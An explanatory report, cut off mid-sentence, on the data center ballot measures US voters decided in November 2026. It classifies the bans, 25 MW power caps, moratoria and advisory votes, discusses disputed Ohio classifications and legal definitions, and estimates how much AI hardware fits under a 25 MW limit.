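# Types of data center restrictions approved by US voters in November 2026

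## The 41 votes and the kinds of law they made

A data center is a building or campus of computer servers, with the power supply, network links and cooling they need. Local governments in the United States have much of the say over where data centers can be built, and in 2026 residents increasingly put that decision on the ballot. On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. The side that wanted fewer data centers won 40 of the votes. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a tracker from the lobbying firm Duane Morris Government Strategies, calls this the largest wave of such votes on record.

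Artificial intelligence is the reason many of these buildings are so large. AI models run on large numbers of graphics processors, which give off intense heat. Newer AI facilities often pipe chilled fluid straight to the chips instead of cooling the room with air (Rockefeller Institute, 2026). The usual measure of a data center's size is the electricity it can draw at one time, in megawatts (MW). Here, a large AI data center means a site that mainly trains or runs AI models and draws roughly 100 MW or more. Meta's planned site in Piqua, Ohio, a city of 20,000 people, would draw up to 1,400 MW (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Reporters and campaigners often use the looser term "hyperscale", which Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* defines as a large, warehouse-sized facility.

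Most of the residents' objections follow from that size. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) lists energy costs, pollution, water use, noise and the loss of farmland. A large data center can use as much electricity as 100,000 homes and up to five million gallons of water a day, according to figures the Ohio Capital Journal took from the state's utility consumer advocate and an environmental institute. Supporters point to jobs, investment, new infrastructure and property tax revenue. A report from the Ohio Chamber of Commerce credits the state's roughly 200 data centers with more than 95,000 jobs as of 2024. A critic of the projects told WYSU (2026), a public radio station, that a facility employs at most about 50 people once it is running. Both figures may be correct, since the critic meant permanent staff at one site and the Chamber counted every job it traces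 to the industry.

### The count

Ohio held 21 of the 41 measures, spread over 18 communities, and Illinois held seven. Maine had four, Kansas three, and California, Florida, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin one each. The fullest breakdown is *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), from Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks US elections. It reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The remaining vote favored the industry. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected an extra review for certain developments, including data centers. That result left the town's existing process unchanged and did not approve any project.

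Seventeen of the 27 approved measures are full or partial bans. Bonatesta counts five full bans (three in Ohio, one in California and one in Florida) and twelve partial bans (eight in Ohio, three in Kansas and one in Maine). The partial bans range from bans with narrow exceptions to bans on large facilities only, so a small server building might be illegal in one of these places and legal in another.

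Three more approved measures are six-month moratoria, all in Maine. That leaves seven:

- Two measures in Adams County, Ohio, brought zoning to unincorporated land, so that a data center there would first need a site zoned for a compatible use.
- Two in Illinois were non-binding statements of opposition.
- Grove City, Ohio, and Janesville, Wisconsin, made certain large projects subject to a public vote.
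- Perry, an Ohio village, required hyperscale developers who seek certain tax incentives to give the community a financial guarantee.

Seven of the 13 rejected measures were non-binding expressions of support: five in Illinois, one in New Jersey and one in Ohio. Four others were rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio. Voters in Boulder City, Nevada, refused to add data centers to the approved uses of one tract, and voters in Ashville, Ohio, refused to uphold a resolution that set out terms for the village's negotiations with the data center company EdgeConneX.

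Voters favored restrictions in 40 of the 41 contests, but only 25 of those results created a new rule. Nine were non-binding, including all seven in Illinois, so the state with the second-largest number of contests changed no law. In another six, in Wilmington, Boulder City and Ashville, voters stopped a proposal from going ahead without creating a new prohibition. Bonatesta counts only five of the 25 new rules as full bans.

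The November votes were part of a longer series. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counts 46 results against development and one for it in the year to 13 November. Four more measures were due in December: two on bond financing in Clarksville, Arkansas, a 180-day moratorium in Hollis, Maine, and a 25 MW limit in Mandan, North Dakota. None of the year's measures was statewide. The sponsors of an Ohio constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 MW missed a July deadline for 413,487 signatures and, Montminy reports, now aim for November 2027. Ohio had 125 local moratoria in place before the new results took effect, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*.

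### Content and legal instrument

News reports on these votes tend to confuse what a measure forbids, delays or requires with what kind of legal instrument it is. The kind of instrument determines whether the result binds anyone and how hard it is to undo.

An outright ban forbids data centers of any size as a main land use anywhere in a municipality. A power cap forbids only those above a stated electricity demand. Most of the Ohio measures that Ballotpedia classes as partial bans appear to be power caps set at 25 MW. Either kind of law would block a large AI data center, which would need at least four times that much power, but a power cap could still allow a hospital's or a bank's server building. A moratorium temporarily stops applications or permits while a local government writes rules. A voter-approval requirement means that a project above a stated size or cost must win its own public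 vote.

A charter is a city's basic law, and a charter amendment ranks above ordinances, the ordinary local laws that a council passes. An initiative is a new measure that citizens put on the ballot by petition. In a referendum, voters decide whether something their local government has already adopted takes effect; a rezoning referendum does this for a particular change in permitted land use. An advisory question has no legal force. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, found in September that 31 of the 38 measures then known had qualified by petition and that local governing bodies had referred the other seven.

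Measures with the same content can differ in legal force. Three Maine towns approved binding six-month moratoria. Voters in Bloomington, Illinois, also backed a pause, but the question was advisory, so the city can still process applications. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, correctly writes that communities in Illinois backed a moratorium, but a reader could still think that permits had stopped.

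Charter amendments also differed widely in what they restricted. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a data center ban into its charter. Grove City's measure, which the Franklin County Board of Elections lists as a charter amendment by petition in its *2026 General Certified Questions and Issues*, keeps data centers legal but requires a vote on the larger ones. Trapnell lists Sunbury, Ohio, among the cities that banned only data centers using more than 25 MW, although the new charter section is headed "Prohibition of Construction of a Data Center", according to 1808Delaware (2026), a local news site.

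By Montminy's count, a yes vote limited or conditioned data centers in 28 measures and allowed or supported them in 13. But CNBC, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), described all 41 as measures that would restrict construction. The Wilmington measure shows how the confusion arises. The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*, a reprint from the Ohio Capital Journal, says city leaders asked voters to rezone four parcels. Ballotpedia adds that residents petitioned for a referendum to overturn the rezoning, which was meant for a $6 billion data center. Voting no, against the rezoning, was therefore the restrictive choice.

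Published lists disagree most about the Ohio bans. Trapnell names five communities with outright bans (Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana), while Bonatesta counts only three full bans, so at least two of the five must fall into another of Ballotpedia's categories. The Blade's *Ohio voters reject large data centers in all 10 communities* (2026) lists ten places with bans on the ballot, while Ballotpedia lists eleven, including partial bans. The Highland County Press article reports that nine communities followed the model of the proposed 25 MW constitutional amendment. It calls that proposal a "moratorium", although the amendment would prohibit such data centers outright rather than pause them. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) says that voters in nine states either banned construction or halted every planned facility,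 but that description does not fit the advisory votes or Perry's financial guarantee.

Some of the apparent conflict comes only from differences in scope. Montminy sorts all 50 measures the tracker found for the year, not the 41 from November, into 24 bans and moratoria, ten advisory questions, nine votes on specific projects and seven approval or zoning rules. The disagreement over Piqua or Urbana is more serious because it concerns what a developer may still build there. Only the adopted text can resolve it.

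The table sets out the main measures of 3 November. Its vote shares come from The Highland County Press.

| Place | Content | Instrument | Result | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edgewater, Florida | Outright ban | Charter amendment | Approved | Yes |
| Piqua, Ohio | Ban; lists differ on whether it is total | Local law by popular vote | Approved, about 2 to 1 | Yes |
| Trenton, Ohio | Power cap at 25 MW | Charter amendment by petition | Approved | Yes |
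| Sunbury, Ohio | Power cap at 25 MW | Charter amendment by petition | Approved | Yes |
| Three towns in Maine | Six-month moratorium | Separate local vote in each town | Approved | Yes, until it expires |
| Grove City, Ohio | Public vote on projects above 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day; impact standards | Charter amendment by petition | Approved | Yes |
| Janesville, Wisconsin | Public vote on development above $450 million at one former industrial site | Initiative | Approved | Yes, for that site |
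| Perry, Ohio | Financial guarantee | Initiative | Approved, over 87% | Yes, for developers who seek certain tax incentives |
| Adams County, Ohio (two measures) | Zoning for unincorporated land | Zoning regulations by popular vote | Approved | Yes |
| Wilmington, Ohio (four measures) | Rezoning for a data center | Referendum | Rejected, roughly 80% against | Yes; the rezoning fails |
| Boulder City, Nevada | Data centers as an approved use on one tract | Question referred by the city | Rejected | The existing list of uses stands |
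| Ashville, Ohio | Terms for talks with EdgeConneX | Referendum on a village resolution | Rejected | The resolution falls |
| Bloomington, Illinois | Pause on data centers | Advisory question | Approved | No |
| Four townships in Madison County, Illinois | Permission for data centers | Advisory question | Rejected | No |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Extra review of certain developments | Initiative | Rejected | No new rule |

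### Where each form meets a project

A developer needs several approvals before a large data center can open. Their order varies from place to place, and some usually proceed in parallel, but land approvals come early. If the site's zoning doesn't permit a data center, the developer asks the local government to rezone it. Outright bans and power caps apply at this stage. A ban prevents any landowner in the municipality from building a data center, while a cap prevents them from building one above the power limit. A rezoning referendum applies at the same stage, but only to particular parcels. Janesville's measure applies slightly earlier, because the city may not lease or sell the site for a project above the cost threshold until voters agree. Ashville's vote came earlier still, while the village and the company were negotiating.

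Once the land is zoned for the project, the developer submits a site plan covering layout, access roads, drainage, noise and similar matters, then applies for building permits. Under a moratorium, officials stop taking applications or stop issuing permits until the period ends. Grove City's rule adds a public vote and impact standards for the projects it covers. From this stage on, a developer that already holds valid permits, or has relied on them to a degree the law recognizes, may have vested rights, which protect it from later rules.

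Electricity and water involve other decision-makers. The developer contracts with a utility, usually under state regulation, or arranges its own supply. Near Upper Sandusky, Ohio, Smartland Energy proposed a 150 MW gas plant that would sell power directly to a data center on the neighboring parcel. Backup generators can need their own permits, and Virginia has revised its guidance on them, according to a survey of state policy by the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). Water may come from a municipal system or under a state permit; MultiState's *State Data Center Policy 101* (2025) cites a Minnesota law that requires a separate water permit process for data centers. The November measures do not regulate the grid connection. A power cap uses megawatts only to define which buildings the municipality will allow.

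The negotiations also cover tax incentives and public financing. Under Perry's guarantee, a developer owes the village nothing if it forgoes the specified incentives. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute, estimates that Texas and Virginia each lose more than $1 billion a year in revenue to data center subsidies. McGuireWoods reports that two governors have restricted incentives themselves: Ohio's suspended new requests for tax exemptions, and Illinois's ordered a pause on new incentive agreements from 1 July 2026. Losing an incentive makes a project more expensive but not unlawful. McCauley makes the same distinction about Clarksville, where the votes concern bonds and do not directly decide whether the data center gets built.

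An advisory question has no legal effect at any of these stages. Its influence is political and depends on whether officials are willing to defy their voters. After November, officials had some reason to be cautious. In Piqua, residents voted for the ban and, on the same day, recalled the mayor and two other city commissioners who had approved Meta's project.

### Home rule

American cities and towns have no independent standing under the federal constitution, so they can write binding rules of this kind only if their state allows it. Home rule is a grant, in a state constitution or statute, that lets local governments make their own laws on local matters without asking the legislature each time. States differ in how broad that grant is and in which decisions residents can force onto a ballot. In Ohio, the constitution lets residents propose charter amendments by petition. When Trenton's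 council refused to certify such a petition for a data center measure, the state supreme court ordered the council to put it to voters, as Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026) reported. Voters approved the limit, and a lawsuit has since been filed over it. Residents of Independence, Missouri, could not force a vote on a tax incentive for a data center. City officials said the charter did not permit a referendum on it, and in March 2026 a judge agreed that the ordinance was not open to one. States can also use preemption, the displacement of a local rule by state or federal law, to narrow the powers they have granted. South Dakota's legislature instead passed an act in March 2026 that preserves local authority to regulate, limit or prohibit data centers.

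## Outright bans

An outright ban's reach depends on how it defines a data center, which acts it forbids and what it exempts. Ballotpedia's November count includes five full bans. Two are the Alhambra and Edgewater measures, the only ones held in California and Florida, respectively. The other three, in Ohio, are harder to identify.

### Alhambra and Edgewater

*Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026) reports that about 82% of voters in Alhambra, a city in Los Angeles County, approved Measure DB. The ballot question asked whether to adopt an ordinance affirming the city council's existing ban and prohibiting data centers "in all zones of the City". *Alhambra and Emporia Put Data Center Bans on the November 3 Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes the city's resolution, says the ordinance defines a data center by its primary use, which is analyzing, processing,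 storing, converting, transmitting, distributing and managing electronic data. The ordinance exempts a data facility that is incidental to another primary use and supports only that use's on-site operations.

The council first adopted a definition of data centers, then added them to the list of prohibited facilities in office and industrial zones, and on 27 July voted 5 to 0 to put a citywide ban on the ballot. LAist describes the measure as an expansion of the earlier prohibition, while the ballot question refers to affirming it. Both may be right if the measure confirmed the ban in some zones and extended it to the rest. The extension probably matters less than requiring voter approval to change the ban, because developers of large data centers would normally look for industrial land, where the ban already applied. In their ballot argument, council members said the measure would prevent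 any change to the ban "without the consent of Alhambra voters".

Voters in Edgewater, a small city on Florida's Atlantic coast, added a ban to the city charter, with about 77% in favor. Williams writes that nobody may approve, construct, expand or operate a new data center in the city. The ban on approval applies to city officials, so they cannot grant exceptions. The ban on construction applies to landowners and builders. The ban on operation matters most for a company that wants to move servers into an existing warehouse, where there may be little to build. According to ClickOrlando's *Edgewater to weigh permanent data center ban* (2026), the proposal would also stop the city from adopting later policies that allow data centers.

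The acts that Williams and ClickOrlando describe concern data centers in general, though local coverage often described a ban on "AI data centers". FOX 35 Orlando's *Edgewater approves ban on AI data centers as Orange County weighs moratorium* (2026) used that phrase in September, when city leaders unanimously approved a ban before the public vote. A ban on AI facilities alone would be difficult to enforce, because the same building can hold AI servers or ordinary ones, and a new tenant can switch between them.

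Florida's new data center law defines a "large-scale data center" as one with a monthly peak load of 50 MW or more, according to Putnam County (2026), where an official proposed that the county adopt the same definition. If Edgewater's charter used that definition, the city would have a 50 MW power cap rather than an outright ban. Neither Williams nor ClickOrlando mentions a threshold, and Ballotpedia counts the measure as a full ban, so it more likely bans all data centers. The Daytona Chamber, a business group in Edgewater's county, says it "remains unclear" whether Florida law permits such local bans.

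### The disputed Ohio measures

Trapnell lists two more outright bans in Ohio than Ballotpedia counts. Upper Sandusky and Urbana are the weakest entries on the longer list.

WBNOWQCT's *Voters approve charter amendments last week that restrict data centers* (2026), a local radio report, groups Upper Sandusky's amendment with those in Oregon and Defiance and says it restricts the size of data centers. Trapnell lists the Oregon and Defiance amendments as 25 MW limits, so Upper Sandusky's probably caps power too.

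The evidence on Urbana comes from the petition campaign. In July, WYSO's *Two Urbana residents start petitions in response to data center dispute* (2026) said that the proposed charter amendment would prohibit "hyperscale" data centers and that only another ballot issue could reverse it. Nicole Nawman, who started the petition, was also the county's lead organizer for Conserve Ohio, the group behind the proposed statewide 25 MW amendment, so it would be natural for her to use the group's wording. After the election, a photo caption in Martinez-Smiley's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026) called the measure a "data center ban", which looks like shorthand.

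If Urbana's charter uses the word "hyperscale" without a numerical threshold, the city could face a dispute over what the ban covers. The City of Tucson's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), written for a proposed zoning change in Arizona, says the term has no official definition. A developer could then argue that a 40 MW building is not hyperscale.

Without Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Trapnell's list contains Granville, Hubbard and Piqua, which matches Ballotpedia's total of three. This suggests that those are the three full bans, but another count makes that less certain. The Highland County Press traces nine Ohio measures to the 25 MW proposal, while Ballotpedia lists only eight partial bans in the state. If both numbers are right, at least one of Ballotpedia's full bans began as a copy of the 25 MW text. Local organizers may have deleted the threshold, or someone may have misclassified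 a measure. The Blade also described voters in all ten communities on its list as rejecting "large" data centers. Granville and Hubbard are best treated as probable outright bans, and the same doubt applies to Piqua's measure.

Classifying the Ohio measures by title overcounts outright bans, which partly explains the confusion. The title of Ballotpedia's *Ohio Prohibition of Data Center Construction Amendment (2026)* leaves out the proposed statewide amendment's 25 MW threshold, and the heading of Sunbury's charter section has a similar omission.

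### Where the definition draws the line

Alhambra's ban has the most detailed wording of the November bans described here, so it is a good one to check against buildings that are not obviously data centers.

A hospital's server room should be allowed because the servers support the hospital, which is the primary use. But the exemption covers only on-site operations, and many hospital groups run records for outlying clinics from a central room. If "facility" in the definition means the whole hospital, the room is still allowed, since a hospital does not mainly process data. If it means the room itself, serving the clinics could take the room outside the exemption. A city would be unlikely to pursue such a case, but a hospital planning a separate server building would want the question settled before spending the money.

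Paris, Texas, excludes server rooms, telecommunications rooms and computer closets from its definition of a data center when they are clearly accessory to a building's main use. The *Data Center Ordinance Draft* (2026) from Birmingham, Alabama, allows accessory data centers in several zones but forbids their owners to lease them to third parties. This would stop a company from building an oversized server hall beside a small office and renting out the spare capacity.

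In June 2026, Monterey Park became the first California city to ban data centers by popular vote. Ballotpedia's *Monterey Park, California, Measure NDC, Prohibit Data Centers Measure (June 2026)* quotes an exemption for accessory data processing facilities on less than one acre. The exemption could cover a server room at a hospital on a ten-acre campus only if the one-acre limit applies to the server space rather than the whole lot. In April, staff told the Monterey Park City Council (2026) that the city's companion ordinances would allow enclosed server rooms used solely for the main business on the same site but prohibit independent commercial data processing.

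A telephone exchange is a harder case than a hospital. Its main job is to transmit and distribute data, now mostly digital, for customers elsewhere, so the exemption for incidental facilities does not help. A phone company would have to argue that an exchange falls outside the definition. In Bot Mutiny's version, the list of functions is joined by "and", so the company could say that a data center must perform all of them, including storage and analysis, and that an exchange does not. The Paris exclusion would not settle the matter either, because it applies to a telecommunications room inside another building, not to a stand-alone exchange. Alhambra's voters probably did not have telephone exchanges in mind, but the measure's wording comes close to covering them.

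Alhambra's definition covers a cryptocurrency mine because it is a building full of computers used primarily to process data, regardless of what the calculations are for. That breadth has a practical purpose, since a mine already has the heavy electrical equipment that an AI operator needs. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Opponents Trying to Use the Ballot* (2026) shows a mining site that Bitdeer Technologies was building in Massillon, Ohio. By the end of the decade, the company hopes to run AI data centers that can draw hundreds of megawatts. If a ban named only AI facilities, a mine could open, and the city would have to argue later about its conversion.

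An outright ban differs most clearly from a power cap in how it treats small data centers. Alhambra's ordinance prohibits a 5 MW data center that rents space to local firms, because data processing is its main use and its customers are off-site, while a 25 MW cap would allow it. Such data centers are not rare. Tucson counts at least six operating as a primary use within the city, ranging from roughly 3,200 square feet, about the size of a large house, to 39,000. Residents who voted for a ban because they feared a hyperscale campus also banned buildings like these, which few of them would notice.

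Whether an existing data center may add AI servers is a separate question that depends on which acts the bans forbid. American zoning law generally lets a lawful use continue after the rules change but often restricts its growth. Edgewater's measure expressly mentions expansion, but Williams describes the four prohibitions as applying to "new" data centers. On the narrowest reading, an older facility could still grow. The ban on expansion would then add almost nothing, since nobody could lawfully build a new data center to expand. A court might prefer a reading that covers older sites too, which would give the mention of expansion some effect.

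Someone would still have to decide what counts as expansion. An operator that replaces ordinary servers with AI equipment can use much more electricity without adding floor space. If expansion means a larger building, this would be allowed. A power cap could be stricter, since a site that went from 20 MW to 30 MW would cross a 25 MW limit. But the proposed Ohio amendment prohibits the *construction* of data centers above 25 MW, so an owner could argue that replacing servers is not construction.

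### What a ban adds for a large AI project

A 25 MW cap is enough to block large AI projects. Henry (2026) writes in *Data center ban won't be on fall ballot* that the proposed Ohio limit alone "would prevent most modern data centers". An outright ban would also rule out the smaller projects that a cap allows.

An outright ban leaves developers no lawful first phase to build and no size threshold to dispute. Under a cap, a developer can build a small first phase, connect it to the grid and lobby for a higher limit once the facility is paying local taxes. It can also test whether several 24 MW buildings count as one data center or many. A ban also excludes the smaller AI sites that a cap allows. Training a leading model takes a very large facility, but a company can run a finished model for customers from much smaller ones.

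An outright ban gives a city more certainty than a cap, but it also excludes small facilities that serve ordinary businesses. If a city is only concerned about a large AI campus, a cap achieves nearly the same result without excluding those facilities. A ban makes more sense for a city that expects developers to work around a cap, or that also objects to small data centers.

### Live proposals and bans in advance

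At least three of the seven places on the longest list of outright bans had a disputed data center project. All three are in Ohio. The project in Piqua was Meta's. In Urbana, opponents used an online petition, *No Data Centers in Champaign County, Ohio!*, to object to a proposed site near a new school, a nursing home and condominiums. Smartland Energy's plan near Upper Sandusky dated from June and covered 146 acres. Angela Huffman, a local farmer quoted in the Highland County Press, put the cost of that data center at nearly $1 billion.

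Edgewater acted before any company had proposed an AI data center in the city or anywhere else in Volusia County, according to WFTV's *Edgewater residents to vote on potential AI data center bans this November* (2026). Mayor Diezel Depew was worried about undeveloped industrial land, and the city had already halted building in 2025 because of flooding. Alhambra may also have acted in advance. Its council sent the ban to voters in July, after Monterey Park's June election, and Bot Mutiny's summary of the resolution mentions no pending project. Trapnell names no project in Granville or Hubbard, so their motives are unclear.

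Edgewater banned data centers entirely even though it had no live proposals, while Urbana and Upper Sandusky, which did, probably adopted size limits. This is likely because Ohio's campaigners had a ready-made text for a 25 MW limit, which was enough to stop the projects they opposed. Piqua may be an exception, and seven places are too few to establish a pattern.

A city's ban normally applies only within the city's boundary. Huffman described the site of the active Smartland project as "right outside Upper Sandusky". If it lies beyond the city limits, the charter amendment would apply only if the city annexed the land. WBNOWQCT reports that, according to local officials, the votes in Upper Sandusky, Oregon and Defiance had already led a developer to abandon a significant project, but it does not identify the project.

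Edgewater's charter also covers only part of the development that most concerned the city's mayor, Deering Park, which spans more than 70,000 acres in Edgewater and neighboring New Smyrna Beach. Volusia County's council has asked its staff to prepare a ban on large-scale data centers for land outside the cities. According to the Daytona Chamber, that ordinance would affect only one 40-acre parcel, and any wider restriction would have to come from the individual cities.

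## Limits on electricity demand

The power caps that Ohio voters approved in November 2026 mostly follow a proposed amendment to the state constitution that included a 25 MW limit. Its sponsors ran out of time to collect signatures for the 2026 ballot, and local organizers put the same limit into city charters instead.

The statewide proposal would prohibit building new infrastructure for a data center or modifying an existing building to house one. It defines a data center as a facility used mainly or only for "digital information services" whose "aggregate monthly demand or peak load" is above 25 MW, according to Dayton Daily News' *New data center ban amendment proposal to start gathering signatures*.

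The proposal's definition of a data center includes the power threshold, so a server building that draws 20 MW does not count as one. The proposal is therefore a power cap, despite its title, "Prohibition of Construction of a Data Center".

### The local versions

Trenton's amendment has the clearest link to the statewide text. According to Owens and Baurichter's *Verified Complaint for Writ of Mandamus in an Expedited Election Matter* (2026), it added Section 9.06 to the city charter, and the county elections board filed the petition under the statewide title. Both lawyers, who wrote the complaint for Trenton's petitioners, had also worked on the state campaign. The Ohio Attorney General's letter *Prohibition of Construction of a Data Center* (2026) names Austin Baurichter among that campaign's petitioners and Nick Owens as their attorney.

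Some accounts of the Trenton measure leave out its 25-megawatt threshold. Knobel (2026), in *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*, reported an 80–20 vote for a size limit, while Nissley (2026) covered the same result under the title *Trenton votes to ban data centers*. The Supreme Court of Ohio's *State ex rel. Blankenship v. Trenton City Council* (2026) also omits the threshold when it introduces the amendment, describing a new charter section that would prohibit the construction of data centers in the city. The court was deciding whether the petition had enough signatures, so the definition of a data center did not affect its ruling.

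Sunbury's amendment is Section 11.05 of its charter and, as 1808Delaware reported, has the same heading as the statewide proposal. The evidence for the other cities is more about the limit than the wording. Trapnell lists 25 MW limits in Defiance and Oregon. *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (Costello and Nissley, 2026) includes Conneaut among the places that voted to restrict hyperscale developments, so its limit is probably also 25 MW. Small differences in the definitions could still matter, as explained below.

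WHIO, a broadcaster in the Dayton area, reported that the statewide text also requires a permitted facility to occupy a building under 5,000 square feet. That would make the measure much stricter and exclude most ordinary commercial data centers, including the larger ones in Tucson, which reach 39,000 square feet. But this requirement is much less well supported than the power limit. The definition in the Dayton Daily News has no floor-area test, and neither does the summary in *Proposed constitutional amendment seeks to ban data center construction in Ohio* (Jarrell, 2026).

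### Where the number came from

Five residents of southwest Ohio submitted the proposal on 16 March 2026. The attorney general, Dave Yost, certified its title and summary ten days later but warned that certification did not mean the amendment was enforceable or constitutional. On 2 April the Ohio Ballot Board voted unanimously to keep the proposal as a single measure. Splitting it would have at least doubled the signatures needed, according to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026).

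The volunteers, led by residents of Brown and Adams counties, then had about three months to collect more than 413,000 valid signatures. The Tribune Chronicle's *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (2026) reports that the group, by then called Conserve Ohio, had 76,626 signatures in its database, less than a fifth of the requirement, when it gave up on the 2026 ballot.

The next attempt will need more signatures. Ohio requires signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the latest election for governor, with at least 5% in each of 44 counties, according to the Ohio Attorney General. Every additional 100,000 votes therefore raises the requirement by 10,000 signatures. Kasler (2026) reported in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* that record turnout in November, when Ohio elected a governor, has made the group's task harder.

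A few volunteers could gather enough signatures for a city charter amendment, while the state campaign could not gather enough across Ohio's 88 counties. A charter petition needs signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last municipal election, which came to 128 in Trenton. In Johnstown, another Ohio city, organizers of a similar petition had 133 valid signatures, enough to qualify, but submitted them only two days before the November ballot deadline (The Reporting Project's *Petition to ban large scale data centers in Johnstown has enough signatures*).

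Baurichter told Jarrell that the reasons for the proposal were environmental harm, strain on the energy supply and the number of "intersecting concerns" that data centers raise, but these do not explain the 25 MW threshold. A more likely source is the electricity tariff of AEP Ohio, a large utility. According to Hall (2026) on Ohio State University's agricultural law blog, state regulators approved the tariff in July 2025. It requires a data center with a load of 25 MW or more to pay for at least 85% of the capacity it commits to, under a 12-year contract, so that households do not end up paying for equipment built for data centers. A manufacturers' group argued for a 50 MW threshold and appealed.

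Ohio regulators were already using 25 MW to separate large data centers from other customers when the petitioners chose their limit. The petitioners may have borrowed the figure, though the match could be a coincidence. The development nearest them, in Adams County, doesn't explain the choice, because a limit of 50 MW or even 99 MW would also have blocked it. The utility AES Ohio reported a request for power there that would start at about 100 MW in 2028 and reach roughly 1,300 MW by March 2032, according to Hoodline's *Adams County locals take big swing at monster data center power grab* (2026).

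### Piqua

It is unclear whether Piqua's measure is a cap or a ban. *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (Ali, 2026) reports that voters chose to "prohibit data center development", and Trapnell lists the measure as an outright ban, but Trenton's cap was described in the same way. The answer depends on whether Piqua's definition of a data center includes a threshold.

The Reporting Project describes Granville's measure, which Trapnell also lists as an outright ban, as a "large data-center ban amendment" and compares it to Johnstown's. If Granville adopted a cap, that could explain the one extra copy of the 25 MW text in The Highland County Press' count without Piqua having adopted one too. This makes an outright ban in Piqua slightly more likely than a cap, but it is an inference from other people's lists, and the wording of the adopted measure could disprove it.

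The answer would affect people who want to build small facilities, such as a 5 MW data center that rents server space to local businesses. It makes no difference to Meta's project, which at up to 1,400 MW is 56 times the size a 25 MW cap would allow.

Piqua's voters also changed who would apply the rule by recalling three commissioners on 3 November, all by wide margins. The dispute had been building for months. About three dozen people demonstrated outside city hall before a commission meeting, according to WHIO's *‘We’ve been ignored;’ Community gathers for another protest against data center plans*. The recall was formally a special election, and residents had to take an extra step to vote in it, as Mobley (2026) explained beforehand in *Piqua special recall election has its roots in a data center dispute*. A recall does not cancel a permit or a signed agreement, but the officials who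 supported the project will not decide how strictly to interpret a limit on it.

### How much AI hardware fits under 25 MW

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the calculations that AI models need. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a widely used recent system, packs 72 of them into a cabinet that draws about 120 kilowatts (kW). That is roughly 1.7 kW per accelerator, counting its share of the other processors and network equipment in the cabinet. Cooling and electrical losses add perhaps 20% at an efficient site, for a total of about 2 kW. The number that fits is then:

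25,000 kW ÷ 2 kW per accelerator = 12,500 accelerators

This estimate is generous because a real site also needs power for storage and other equipment. Newer accelerators tend to draw more power. At 3 kW each, only about 8,300 would fit, although each would do more work.

The same arithmetic shows how far large AI projects exceed the cap:

| Site or threshold | Power | Multiple of the cap | Accelerators at 2 kW each |
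|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio power cap | 25 MW | 1 | 12,500 |
| First stage of the Adams County request | 100 MW | 4 | 50,000 |
| A 250 MW project | 250 MW | 10 | 125,000 |
| Meta's Central Ohio campus, at one gigawatt | 1,000 MW | 40 | 500,000 |
| Adams County request in 2032 | 1,300 MW | 52 | 650,000 |
| Meta's Piqua project, at its maximum | 1,400 MW | 56 | 700,000 |

Meta's Central Ohio campus is meant to hold what the company calls a gigawatt-scale supercluster, according to Jarrell. A cluster is a group of accelerators that work together. Developers of leading models want very large ones so they can finish a training run sooner or train a bigger model in the same time. To reach 1,000 MW with 24 MW sites, a company would need 42 of them, each with its own land, permits and grid connection, and would have to connect them well enough to train one model across all of them.

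Much AI work fits under the cap, most clearly running a finished model for customers. A model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) takes up about one terabyte if each parameter uses one byte, and a GB200 cabinet has more than 13 terabytes of fast memory. A 25 MW site could hold about 170 such cabinets, each with room for at least one copy of the model. Companies could also adapt existing models or run research experiments there.

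Some AI training would also fit under the cap. Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, one of the most capable models when it came out in 2023. At 40% of their rated speed, 12,500 GB200 accelerators would do about 1.25 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second and reach that total in under three weeks. The cap therefore excludes the largest training sites of 2026 but allows enough computing to train a model on the scale of GPT-4.

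If chips do more work per unit of electricity, a data center limited to 25 MW will be able to do more AI computing without drawing more power. For residents worried about the grid, this is an advantage of limiting megawatts instead of chips or computing speed, but it also means the cap will limit AI itself less over time.

### Which megawatts count

Press descriptions of the proposal often misstate the unit. WYSU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026) refers to data centers that consume more than 25 MW "of power monthly". A megawatt measures how fast a site uses electricity, so it has no monthly total. "Monthly demand" in the amendment most likely means a customer's highest demand in each billing month, which utilities commonly record and charge for when the customer is large.

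If the limit were read as 25 megawatt-hours of electricity a month, it would allow an average draw of only about 34 kW, less than a third of what one GB200 cabinet uses. No one involved in the campaign appears to want that, and the definition refers to megawatts. But the same slip appears in Ellen Essman's June 2026 post on Ohio State's agricultural law blog, which gives the threshold of a state bill, S.B. 381, as 25,000 kilowatt-hours. A city copying the language should take care with the units.

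The definition uses "or" between monthly demand and peak load, so a data center exceeds the limit if either measure does. For example, one that averages 20 MW but reaches 28 MW on the hottest afternoon of the year would exceed the limit.

The harder problem is timing. The text prohibits construction, and a building that does not exist yet has no demand to record. Officials would have to rely on a forecast, and there are at least three to choose from:

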